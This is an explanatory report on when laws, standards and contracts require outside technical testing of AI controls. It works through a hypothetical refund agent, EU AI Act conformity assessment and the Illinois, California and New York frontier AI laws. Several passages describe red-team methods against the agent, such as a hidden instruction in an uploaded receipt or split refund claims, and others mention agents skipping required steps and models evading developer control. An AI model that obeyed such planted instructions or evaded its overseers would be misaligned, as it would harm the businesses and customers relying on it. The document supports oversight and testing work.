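# Independent technical testing of AI controls: when laws, standards and customers require it

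## What does it mean to test an AI control, and how does that differ from reviewing documents?

An AI control is a technical or organisational safeguard meant to keep an AI system's risk within bounds. A filter that stops a chatbot from repeating card numbers is a control, and so is a rule that a manager must approve certain decisions before they take effect. Organisations that build or use AI increasingly also keep documented governance, meaning the policies, risk assessments, records and assigned responsibilities that set out how they manage AI risk. A regulator or customer who wants to know whether the safeguards work can ask to read those documents, or can ask for technical testing, in which someone runs the system or its safeguard under chosen conditions and measures what happens.

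Testing an AI control and reviewing documents about it yield quite different knowledge, but the usual terms don't distinguish them well. Bogen (2025) observed in *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" interchangeably. Even "red-teaming", testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or break its rules, can mean either looking for harms nobody foresaw or checking whether a particular safeguard holds. The difference between testing and document review is easier to see if we take one control and ask what each kind of evidence would show about it.

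### A refund limit

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent, meaning a language model connected to software tools, that can look up orders and pay refunds. The agent must not refund more than $200, and a human supervisor decides anything larger. Several controls support this limit. Some are technical. The model's instructions state the limit, the payment software rejects larger sums, and a monitor raises an alert when refunds to one customer accumulate. Others are organisational. The supervisor reviews large claims, the head of customer service signs off the limit once a year, and an incident procedure sets out who does what after a wrong payment.

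O'Reilly's *Appendix D* reproduces an older assessment guide from NIST, the American standards institute. The guide divides what an assessor examines into specifications (policies, plans, designs), mechanisms built into hardware or software, and activities such as operating and managing the system. The refund limit exists in all three forms, as a line in a policy, a number in the payment software and a habit among supervisors, and these may not match.

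Accountants who examine companies' internal controls assess a control's design separately from its operation. Under *AS 2201*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, a control has design effectiveness if it would achieve its aim when competent people with the right authority operate it as prescribed. It has operating effectiveness if it works as designed. The $200 limit could work as designed and still fail if the software checks each payment separately, because a customer with a $900 claim could collect five payments of $180. A cap on the total per order would fix the design, but it would fail in operation if an engineer switched it off for a weekend sale and forgot to switch it back on.

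The same standard ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and re-performing the control. Asking alone is not enough to show that a control works. To re-perform the refund limit, an auditor would submit a claim for $201 and check whether the software stops it. AS 2201 covers financial reporting and was not written for language models, but its ranking applies reasonably well to AI controls.

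### What each kind of evidence adds

The policy document shows that somebody set a limit and, if it is well written, names the person responsible for it. A careful reader can also catch the five-payments gap before a customer does. But the reader can't tell from the document whether the payment software contains the limit at all. Engineers might have set a ceiling of $2,000 during a trial and left it there, in which case the policy would pass review even though the configuration was wrong.

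A configuration review compares the settings, the code and the model's instructions with the policy. Its most useful finding is probably where the rule is implemented. Two retailers with the same policy may implement it differently, one in the model's written instructions and the other in software that the model cannot override. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats customer-service policies as an example of business rules that prompts alone enforce unreliably, and adds a software monitor that blocks actions that breach policy. Written instructions also vary in how well they work. In *Beyond IVR* (2026), support agents whose prompts followed the structure of the workflow performed more reliably than agents with one fixed prompt.

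Even a rule in software covers only the step it guards. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, including banking and insurance, and scores each run on both its result and whether the agent followed the required procedure. By default, the agent only drafts an action, and the software submits it once the customer has confirmed the details. In the alternative arrangement, the agent can submit the action itself. For one model, gpt-5.4, 20.8% of runs were right on both counts when the software handled submission, compared with 0.8% when the agent could submit. Almost all of that gap came from scoring checks on the submission step. When those checks were excluded, the figures were 20.8% and 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. A hard limit in the refund tool therefore gives a reviewer good evidence about that tool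 but little about the agent's other actions.

So a control can pass a review of its configuration and still fail a check of the logs. For example, the agent may have a second tool, for issuing store vouchers, that nobody thought to cap. Or the setting may be correct on the day of the review but have been wrong for three weeks in June.

Logs are evidence of operating effectiveness because they show what the agent did with real customers over a period. The choice of log matters because a payment ledger records results, while the full action log also records what the agent checked, said and skipped. Yu and colleagues describe a bank customer who disputes a transaction by telephone. If the bank wants written confirmation, a US rule requires it to tell the customer so and provide the address. Two agents can file identical disputes when only one gave this notice, and the final record will not show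 which one did. Across seven models, 582 of 840 runs ended with the right result, but in 466 of those 582 (80%) the agent had broken a required step. In banking, 94% of runs reached the right result, but under 6% also followed the procedure.

A language model judged many of these failures. A human expert agreed with 95% of its failure verdicts on the 120 runs that the team used to tune it, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the pattern, though agreement could be lower on new runs. The reviewers were software engineers, and a failed check does not establish that anything illegal happened. Even if the refund agent's ledger shows no payment above $200, the agent may never have verified who it was paying.

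The supervisor's part of the control needs separate attention because its log consists mostly of approvals, and a supervisor who approves every large refund within four seconds would still leave a complete record of sign-offs. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2019) warned auditors that a signature on a review is by itself little or no evidence that the review works. The auditor has to look at what the reviewer examined, how they followed up anything odd, and whether they had the competence and authority to refuse.

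A log may also be clean only because nothing put the control under strain, as in a quarter when no customer asked the retailer for more than $200. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea faced a similar problem when they tested three models on twelve ordinary office and customer-service tasks, with no attackers involved. In one task, a refund agent had to follow company policy for a customer with an internal risk flag, without revealing the flag. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report that between 15% and 58% of runs across all tasks were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model and the test set-up. They marked a safety criterion "not applicable" whenever the agent never reached the step at which it could go wrong, because otherwise an agent that gave up early would look safe. In one set of runs,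 almost 13% of the safety criteria were marked this way.

A hostile test creates the situations missing from the logs. The tester poses as a customer who claims to be the supervisor, splits one claim into several, hides an instruction in an uploaded receipt, or keeps pleading. A log review may have found no problems because nobody had yet tried any of this, and the agent may fail within the first few hours of testing.

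Before starting, the tester has to decide what counts as a failure, and published benchmarks differ on this. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) puts a support agent with a written policy through 132 cases with simulated customers of different personalities, and counts only an executed tool call as a decision. Under that rule, an agent that writes "your $900 is on its way" but pays nothing has not approved a refund. Yu and colleagues' grading includes restrictions on misleading promises, so the same conversation could fail under their rules. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) counts a prohibited action as a failure even when the tool blocked it. Suppose the refund agent tries to pay $900 and the payment software refuses. The permission limit stopped the payment after the model's instructions failed to prevent the attempt, so a retailer that believed it had two layers of protection has one. A test report that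 gives only the number of excess refunds would not show this.

Hostile tests can also disprove a claim more easily than they can prove it. Under the PCAOB standard, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control fails than to conclude that it works. One $900 payment refutes the claim that the agent never exceeds its limit, while a thousand failed attacks do not establish it. The same standard allows that a control may be effective despite occasional deviations. That tolerance suits clerks who make random mistakes much better than it suits a control under attack, because a customer who finds wording that works once in fifty attempts can keep trying until it succeeds.

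Documents are still needed because a hostile test covers one version of the agent at one time, and somebody must be responsible for checking the limit after the next update. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier work that separates process audits, which examine a company's governance and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which examine the system's properties. They argue for doing both. They link the two through the widely accepted premise that good processes shape how systems behave, which they acknowledge they have not tried to demonstrate. The premise is plausible, but a rule that requires only a process audit depends entirely on it.

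### Who assesses, and what they call the result

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define three types of conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements (ISO/IEC, 2020). In a first-party assessment, the assessor is the organisation that provides the thing being assessed or is itself being assessed. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the thing, as a buyer does. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. If the retailer bought its agent from a software firm, the firm's own testers are the first party, the retailer's testers are the second, and an unconnected laboratory is the third.

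Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who acts for the supplier and under its control still performs a first-party assessment. Other writers use the terms differently. Kim and colleagues call an assessment third-party if the assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which might include employees of the same company. Advocacy groups quoted in NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), a US government report, describe contracted vendors as second-party auditors. Because usage varies, readers need to check how a rule defines "third-party audit" before assuming that the auditor is independent.

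"Audit" is a looser term still. ISO/IEC defines testing as determining a characteristic of something according to a procedure, and an audit as gathering information and evaluating it objectively to see how far something meets requirements set beforehand. An audit can examine a product or a management system. A compliance audit, which examines whether an organisation did what a law, a standard or its own framework requires, can therefore be thorough and honest even if nobody sends the refund agent a message. Bogen contrasts a check under the EU's AI Act that a company keeps sufficient technical records with a check required by the American government's settlement with Meta over housing advertisements. In the Meta settlement, an outside reviewer had to verify that the ad-delivery system met agreed metrics. Both checks work from a defined requirement, but only the second concerned how a system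 behaved.

Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. ISO/IEC call a supplier's own statement a declaration. A certificate's value depends on what it covers. A certificate for the retailer's management system supports the claim that the retailer has a process for setting and reviewing limits. A certificate for the agent itself would have to be based on requirements for the agent.

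Assurance is a conclusion, reasoned from evidence and given with a stated level of confidence, that a claim holds. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial results, sets out the two levels that accountants recognise. For reasonable assurance, the stronger level, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion, such as that the refund limit operated effectively from January to June. Limited assurance involves less work and leaves more risk, and its conclusion is worded negatively, stating that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest the limit had failed.

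The IAASB standard also distinguishes engagements in which the practitioner examines the company's own measurements from those in which the practitioner does the measuring. For AI, this distinction may matter more than the level of assurance. A practitioner could express reasonable assurance about the retailer's report on its own red-teaming, and a reader could easily mistake that for independent red-teaming of the agent.

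### Four steps for reading a rule

Who assesses a control is a separate question from what they examine. NIST makes this explicit in its current guide to assessing security and privacy controls, whose procedures can be used for both self-assessment and independent assessment. Together, the two questions give a scale for placing any law, standard or contract.

| Step | What the rule requires | For the refund agent | What could still be wrong |
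|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Documents | The company writes and keeps policies, risk assessments and records | A refund policy with a $200 limit and a named owner | The software has no limit |
| 2. Own testing | The company tests its system or safeguards | Staff try to obtain a $900 refund and record the results | Staff choose easy attacks or leave out bad results |
| 3. Outside review | An outside party examines documents and processes, which may include the company's test records | An auditor reads the policy, interviews supervisors and inspects the test reports | The agent fails against an attack the company never tried |
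| 4. Outside testing | An outside party runs the system or its safeguards and measures the result | An independent tester tries to obtain a $900 refund | The tester misses an attack, or the agent changes afterwards |

Each step leaves an outsider with less to take on trust, but a later step does not always give a better assessment. A company's own engineers, with full access and a month to work, may learn more about the agent than an auditor who spends two days reading documents. Outsiders, however, have little reason to believe those engineers. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the public and other outside parties do not regard internal audits as credible and independent, partly because companies seldom share the results.

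A rule's step depends on the least a company could do and still comply, not on the rule's title. If the rule requires the retailer to test its agent and have an outside auditor confirm that the tests took place, it reaches step 3, because the auditor checks records of testing. If the rule allows the auditor to run its own tests but doesn't require them, it stays at step 3, because the auditor could finish the job without asking the agent for a refund as a test.

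## When does European Union law require outside testing of AI?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, rarely requires anyone outside a company to test its AI. Most systems the Act classes as high-risk, including software that screens job applicants, need only an assessment by their provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Some biometric systems need an assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state designates to assess conformity. AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure that already applies to the product. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, and the European Commission can choose to run its own tests.

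### Who assesses a high-risk system

A system can be high-risk for one of two reasons. Its purpose may appear in Annex III, a list of eight areas that includes biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Or the system may be a safety component of a product, such as a toy or a medical device, covered by one of the product laws in Annex I.

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online edition of the provision, gives the original wording. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026 available on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, rewrote the part about products. Together they come down to three questions:

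1. Does the system fall under a product law in Section A of Annex I? If so, the provider follows the procedure in that law, even if the system's purpose also appears in Annex III.
2. If not, does its purpose fall under points 2 to 8 of Annex III? If so, the provider assesses the system itself and no notified body takes part.
3. If it is a biometric system, under point 1 of Annex III, has the provider fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that give a presumption of legal compliance) or the common specifications that can stand in for them? If so, it may choose between self-assessment and a notified body. If not, it must use a notified body.

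### A recruitment tool

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applications. Employment is point 4 of Annex III, so the firm assesses the tool itself. Annex VI requires the firm to verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. The firm must also examine its technical documentation to judge whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and verify that its design process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale match that documentation.

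A firm could carry out all three checks without running the tool. Article 9 requires the firm to run it, because providers must test a high-risk system against predefined metrics before putting it on the market. The rules for recruitment tools therefore reach step 2 on the scale set out earlier, the company's own testing. If the tool marks down applicants who took parental leave, the firm will find out only if its tests include applications with such gaps in employment. Nobody outside the firm has to test the tool before employers use its rankings.

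Article 43 of the AI Act assigns hiring and education systems to self-assessment. Verma and colleagues mistakenly list both among the systems that notified bodies evaluate through external audits.

A regulator can still examine the tool after it goes on sale. If the firm, or another company in its group, also built the general-purpose model the tool runs on, the Omnibus puts the tool under the supervision of the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing the Act. The AI Office can order access to such a system and appoint outside experts and auditors. It decides when to use these powers, so it may never examine a particular recruitment tool.

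### A face-recognition system

Suppose a firm sells software that scans a stadium crowd and matches faces against a list of banned supporters. This is remote biometric identification, which point 1 of Annex III covers along with biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. The firm must go to a notified body if there are no harmonised standards or common specifications, if it followed only part of a standard, or if specifications exist and it didn't apply them. If a standard comes with an official restriction, the firm needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

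The firm can choose any notified body. If the firm sells the system to the police, to immigration or asylum authorities, or to an EU institution, a public regulator called the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

The law thus requires outside assessment of biometric systems mostly as a substitute for missing standards. Once a complete set of standards exists and the firm has applied all of it, the firm may assess its face-recognition software itself, just as the recruitment firm may assess its rankings. That might be acceptable if the standards prescribe demanding tests, but the provider would still run those tests itself.

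### What a notified body can do

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure for outside assessment. The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. Its powers are subject to different conditions.

| Power | When the body may use it |
|---|---|
| See the training, validation and testing data in full | Where relevant, and only as far as its task requires |
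| Demand more evidence or further tests from the provider | Where it needs them for a proper assessment |
| Run its own tests | Where the provider's tests do not satisfy it |
| Reach the trained model, including its parameters | Where necessary, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and on a reasoned request |
| Visit premises, audit the provider periodically and run additional tests | While it supervises the approved quality management system |

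In the stadium case, the documentation might report a low error rate. The notified body asks for the test images and finds that nearly all show faces in daylight, although most matches are in the evening. It can require the firm to test again with darker images. If the new results still don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". It can ask for the model's parameters, the numbers the software learned in training, only if these routes fail. EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies to that access.

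This duty to test is the closest Annex VII comes to compulsory outside testing, and it applies only if the notified body is dissatisfied with the firm's own tests. A body that finds the firm's test records convincing can approve the system without testing it. The name of the certificate it then issues, the "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", describes this kind of review fairly accurately. Annex VII therefore guarantees outside review (step 3) but not outside testing (step 4). It is hard to guess how often notified bodies will have to run tests. A provider can't lodge the same application with two bodies at once, but Annex VII doesn't stop it from choosing the body it expects to be easiest to satisfy.

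Annex VII also requires the provider to tell the notified body about any change it intends to make after the assessment that could affect compliance. The body then decides whether to issue a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any substantial modification, even when the provider does the assessment itself. Changes in a system that keeps learning after sale don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

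The Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible for "conformity assessments and tests" of high-risk systems that come under its authority and need a third-party assessment before they go on the market. In practice, these should mostly be biometric systems that either use a model built by the same provider or form part of a very large online platform. The Commission entrusts the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf while the provider pays. The provider therefore seems to lose the choice of assessor, which would remove one obvious incentive for leniency.

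### AI inside regulated products

For AI in a product under Section A of Annex I, the product law determines whether a notified body takes part. High-risk AI does not always need one, even though AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid the notified body by applying harmonised standards in full. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer keeps that option when it adds high-risk AI, but only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

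When a notified body assesses the product, it checks those requirements in the same procedure, with the powers over data, tests and model access that it has under Annex VII. The original Article 43 gave it little more than that. The Omnibus added an assessment of the quality management system and later supervision, including periodic audits and optional extra tests. Outside scrutiny is therefore somewhat broader for the products that still receive it.

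However, fewer products will come under this procedure. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where Article 43 doesn't apply. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. By August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws protect people well enough to justify limiting particular duties under the AI Act, provided the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

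### When the rules start, and who will do the assessing

None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the obligations apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The recitals to the Omnibus, which give the reasons for its provisions, attribute the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their national authorities.

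Systems already on sale have a further exemption. If a provider lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without new certification until it makes a significant change to the design. The stadium firm could put its software on the market in November 2027 and sell the same version for years without involving a notified body. Frequent updates would probably end the exemption sooner, although "significant" is open to interpretation. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

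It is unclear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act. The Omnibus gives no count, but its provisions suggest that designation is at an early stage. It introduces a list of codes for the kinds of AI each body may assess, with separate codes for biometric uses and for technologies such as generative and agentic AI. It also lets organisations apply once for designation under both a product law and the AI Act, where the product law provides for a single application.

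Bodies already designated under product law may temporarily assess high-risk AI in the products that law covers, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This exception does not cover biometric systems, whose assessors need a designation under the AI Act. If the standards are not ready by December 2027, providers of new biometric systems will have to use notified bodies, and there may be too few of them.

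Assessors will also have to work out what a good assessment involves. A draft standard, prEN 18285, would set assessment phases and specify the evidence needed for each of the Act's requirements, according to VDE, a German electrotechnical association. It should make assessments more consistent, but a buyer couldn't tell from that alone whether the assessor ran the system.

### General-purpose models

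The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. These rules cover the model itself, whatever product uses it. The strictest apply to models with systemic risk, meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an online copy of the provision, requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and the provider must document it. Article 55 doesn't mention an outside evaluator. A developer that attacks its own model competently and keeps good records has met this duty, so the legal minimum is again step 2.

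Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model in two situations. It may check whether a provider is complying with the Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. In both cases, it must first consult the board of member-state representatives. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and a provider that refuses access can be fined.

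Detailed rules followed in July 2026. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access may extend to the model's weights (its learned parameters), source code and hosting infrastructure, and may equal or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. A provider that could watch the tests might learn to prepare for them. When it appoints experts, the Commission must consider their ownership links and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months.

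A notified body assessing a face-recognition system must show that every other way of checking the system has failed before it can get access to the model. Evaluators working for the Commission can get a model's weights if the purpose of the evaluation justifies it. But the notified body's review is compulsory, at least while standards are missing, whereas a model could stay on the market for years without a Commission evaluation.

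Frequent evaluations are unlikely because the Commission has limited staff to carry them out. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A few days earlier, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Omnibus requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but sets no number.

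### The Code of Practice

The call for regular outside testing of these models comes from the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Providers may rely on the code to show that they comply with Article 55, or use other adequate means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life and recognises that developers need to keep assessing whether their safeguards work. The chapter is therefore closer to testing controls than Article 55, which mainly concerns the model's risks.

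Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of eight AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, summarises the terms. Evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. The company must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, and versions with the fewest safety measures. Testing those versions shows what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

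A company is exempt from this commitment if it can't find a qualified external evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if it can show that the model is "similarly safe" to one whose compliance with the Code is already established. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. This second exception spares companies from commissioning a full outside study of every minor release, but it deserves some suspicion because, without testing, no one would know whether two models with similar scores respond differently to an attack that the benchmarks don't include.

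The Code also calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They add that external evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The July 2026 regulation is far more specific, but it covers evaluations for the Commission and doesn't bind a signatory that hires its own evaluator.

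For a company that has signed and can use neither exception, the Code reaches step 4. But it can't be read as a general legal requirement. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, such codes have "limited legal effect" and following one gives no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through an implementing act, which could have made the commitments apply more widely.

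It is harder to establish what signatories have done since enforcement began. The AI Office took the first formal step on 24 August 2026, when it sent information requests to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Such requests normally come before any evaluation for compliance, because Article 92 permits one only if the information gathered is insufficient. The AI Office can obtain test reports through a request, but it doesn't test a model by sending one. It remains unclear how many signatories have brought in external evaluators since August because of the Code. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), while its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the EU would keep enforcing its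 rules.

### Is self-assessment good enough?

Recital 125 of the AI Act says that providers should, as a general rule, assess their own systems outside regulated products, at least in an initial phase, because certifiers' experience is in product safety and these systems pose different risks. An organisation that inspects boilers may not know how to find bias in a hiring tool. The provider has the data, the engineers and full access to the model, and it can test during development, when problems are cheaper to fix. It also remains liable to investigation and fines if its assessment is wrong. Requiring an inexperienced outsider to approve every recruitment tool could add months of delay and produce certificates of little value.

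This is a reasonable case for a transition period but a weaker one for a permanent arrangement, because a regulator that investigates after the event needs some reason to look, and a rejected job applicant usually can't tell that a tool treated thousands of similar people the same way.

Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, argued for compulsory outside assessment of general-purpose models while the Code was still in draft. Their main argument was that no settled method exists for testing these models, so a developer decides what to test and how, and then judges its own results. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence that commercial pressure corrupts internal checks. Boeing fits fairly well, but Enron and Wirecard are odd choices because outside auditors approved both companies' accounts for years. Their collapse is at least as good a warning about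 weak external audits.

Their economic argument is stronger. A large car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a small European firm that builds on a leading AI model has to accept the developer's terms. If nobody independent has tested the model, each small firm must test it or trust it. One outside assessment could serve all of them and would cost little compared with training the model. Parts of the industry resisted the requirement throughout the drafting. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* reported that the first draft called for independent expert testing before deployment, including by the AI Office. Soder and Oueslati wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only where a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code kept the default and added the exception for similarly safe models.

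Both sides agree that there are too few competent assessors, but they disagree about whether to wait for more before requiring outside assessment more widely. Under the AI Act, the shortage is a reason to wait. The Commission may extend the notified-body procedure to hiring, education and the other Annex III uses without new legislation, but it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Soder and Oueslati expect capacity to grow only after the law creates demand, because few organisations will hire and train evaluators for work that nobody has to buy. If they are right, waiting for capacity could delay the extension indefinitely.

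## Do American laws require outside audits of AI developers, and do the audits include testing?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must check whether a developer obeyed the law and followed its own safety plan, but can do so without running a model. California and New York make developers describe how they use outside assessors, but neither state requires an audit. Congress has passed no law on the subject. Several bills would go further than Illinois, and some would let the government stop a release. The federal government already examines new models before release under a nominally voluntary arrangement.

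### Who the Illinois Act covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to frontier developers, but only "large" ones need an audit. Frontier developers are companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, as WGLT reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

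The Act covers models based on how much computation was used to train them, so a model that reaches the same ability with less computation falls outside it, however dangerous the model is. The Act also applies to the company that trained the model, not to companies that build on it. The retailer in the earlier example could run its refund agent on a covered model and have no obligations under the Illinois Act.

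The audit is also narrow in subject, because the Act deals with catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An auditor would have no reason to check whether a model marks down job applicants or gives bad medical advice.

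### What the auditor has to check

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including the thresholds at which the developer treats a model's abilities as dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, and the security of the model's weights. Another of the ten is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations.

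That item is the closest the Act comes to independent testing of AI controls, since a mitigation is a control. But the developer only has to describe its approach. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the equivalent wording in California and New York "a self-described policy commitment rather than an affirmative audit mandate". The same could be said of the Illinois wording, which is separate from the Act's audit clause. A developer could presumably write that it uses outside testers when it considers them useful.

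The framework a large developer writes is binding, because the state can fine the developer for breaking it. A company that promises to have an outside laboratory attack its safeguards before every major release breaks the law if it skips the test. This gives developers a reason to promise less, since a company that made no such promise can legally skip the test. Developers can also withdraw a promise if they publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days.

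The fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The auditor writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. In it, the auditor must describe and explain any material deviations, recommend improvements, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the audit's method and what information was reviewed. The Act doesn't set a deadline for the first report. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor from 1 January 2028, so it could arguably sign the contract in December 2028 and publish the result in 2029.

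### Could an auditor finish without running a model?

On a plain reading, nothing in the list of required contents obliges the auditor to send the model any test requests. Suppose a developer's framework says that staff will confirm, before release, that the model's filters block at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. The auditor obtains the staff's test report, which gives a figure of 99.4%, checks that the responsible executive approved the release, and interviews the people who ran the test. The developer has followed its framework, even if the staff tested only crude requests that any filter would catch.

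The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), describes the Act as requiring "third-party audits of AI models", which overstates the requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) refers to audits of "frontier AI developers", which is closer to the Act's text.

The Act can arguably be read as requiring more. The auditor has to assess "internal controls" in detail, but the Act doesn't define them, as DLA Piper points out. Accounting practice ranks re-performing a control as the strongest evidence, so an auditor who follows it might insist on trying the filter. The Act also requires audits to be consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, which could in time call for such tests.

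The rest of the text makes that reading hard to enforce. The only internal control the Act mentions is the appointment of senior staff with enough authority to carry out the framework. The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, but the Act doesn't mention access to the model. The developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying. Those limits suit document review better than testing, and they could make even document review difficult, since auditors normally keep records that support their conclusions.

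Another clause suggests that the legislature had document review in mind. A developer may comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois Act if the state has designated that law as equivalent. To qualify, the federal law must, among other things, require outside audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and of its incident reporting. The auditor would thus examine the developer's assessment without having to make a new one.

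The Illinois audit is at step 3 (outside review) on the four-step scale, but it could still be useful. A developer that knows an outsider will read its test reports has a reason to run the tests it promised and keep honest records. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor who can read the unredacted files is in a good position to notice one.

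### What the state and the public see

The auditor gives the report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, and send a copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may first make cuts needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow.

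State officials receive the redacted version too. DLA Piper found no provision that gives them an explicit right to the full report, although the developer must keep it while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The Act exempts unredacted reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could probably demand one in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and the evidence for them might be in the redacted passages.

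The public may learn more about testing from a separate report, which a large developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include summaries of the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators would have to disclose that. Customers and journalists could then compare developers, which may put more pressure on a reluctant company than a $1 million fine.

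### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework and describe in it how they use third parties to assess risks and mitigations, but neither requires developers to let a third party examine anything. An earlier version of SB 53 required audits, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

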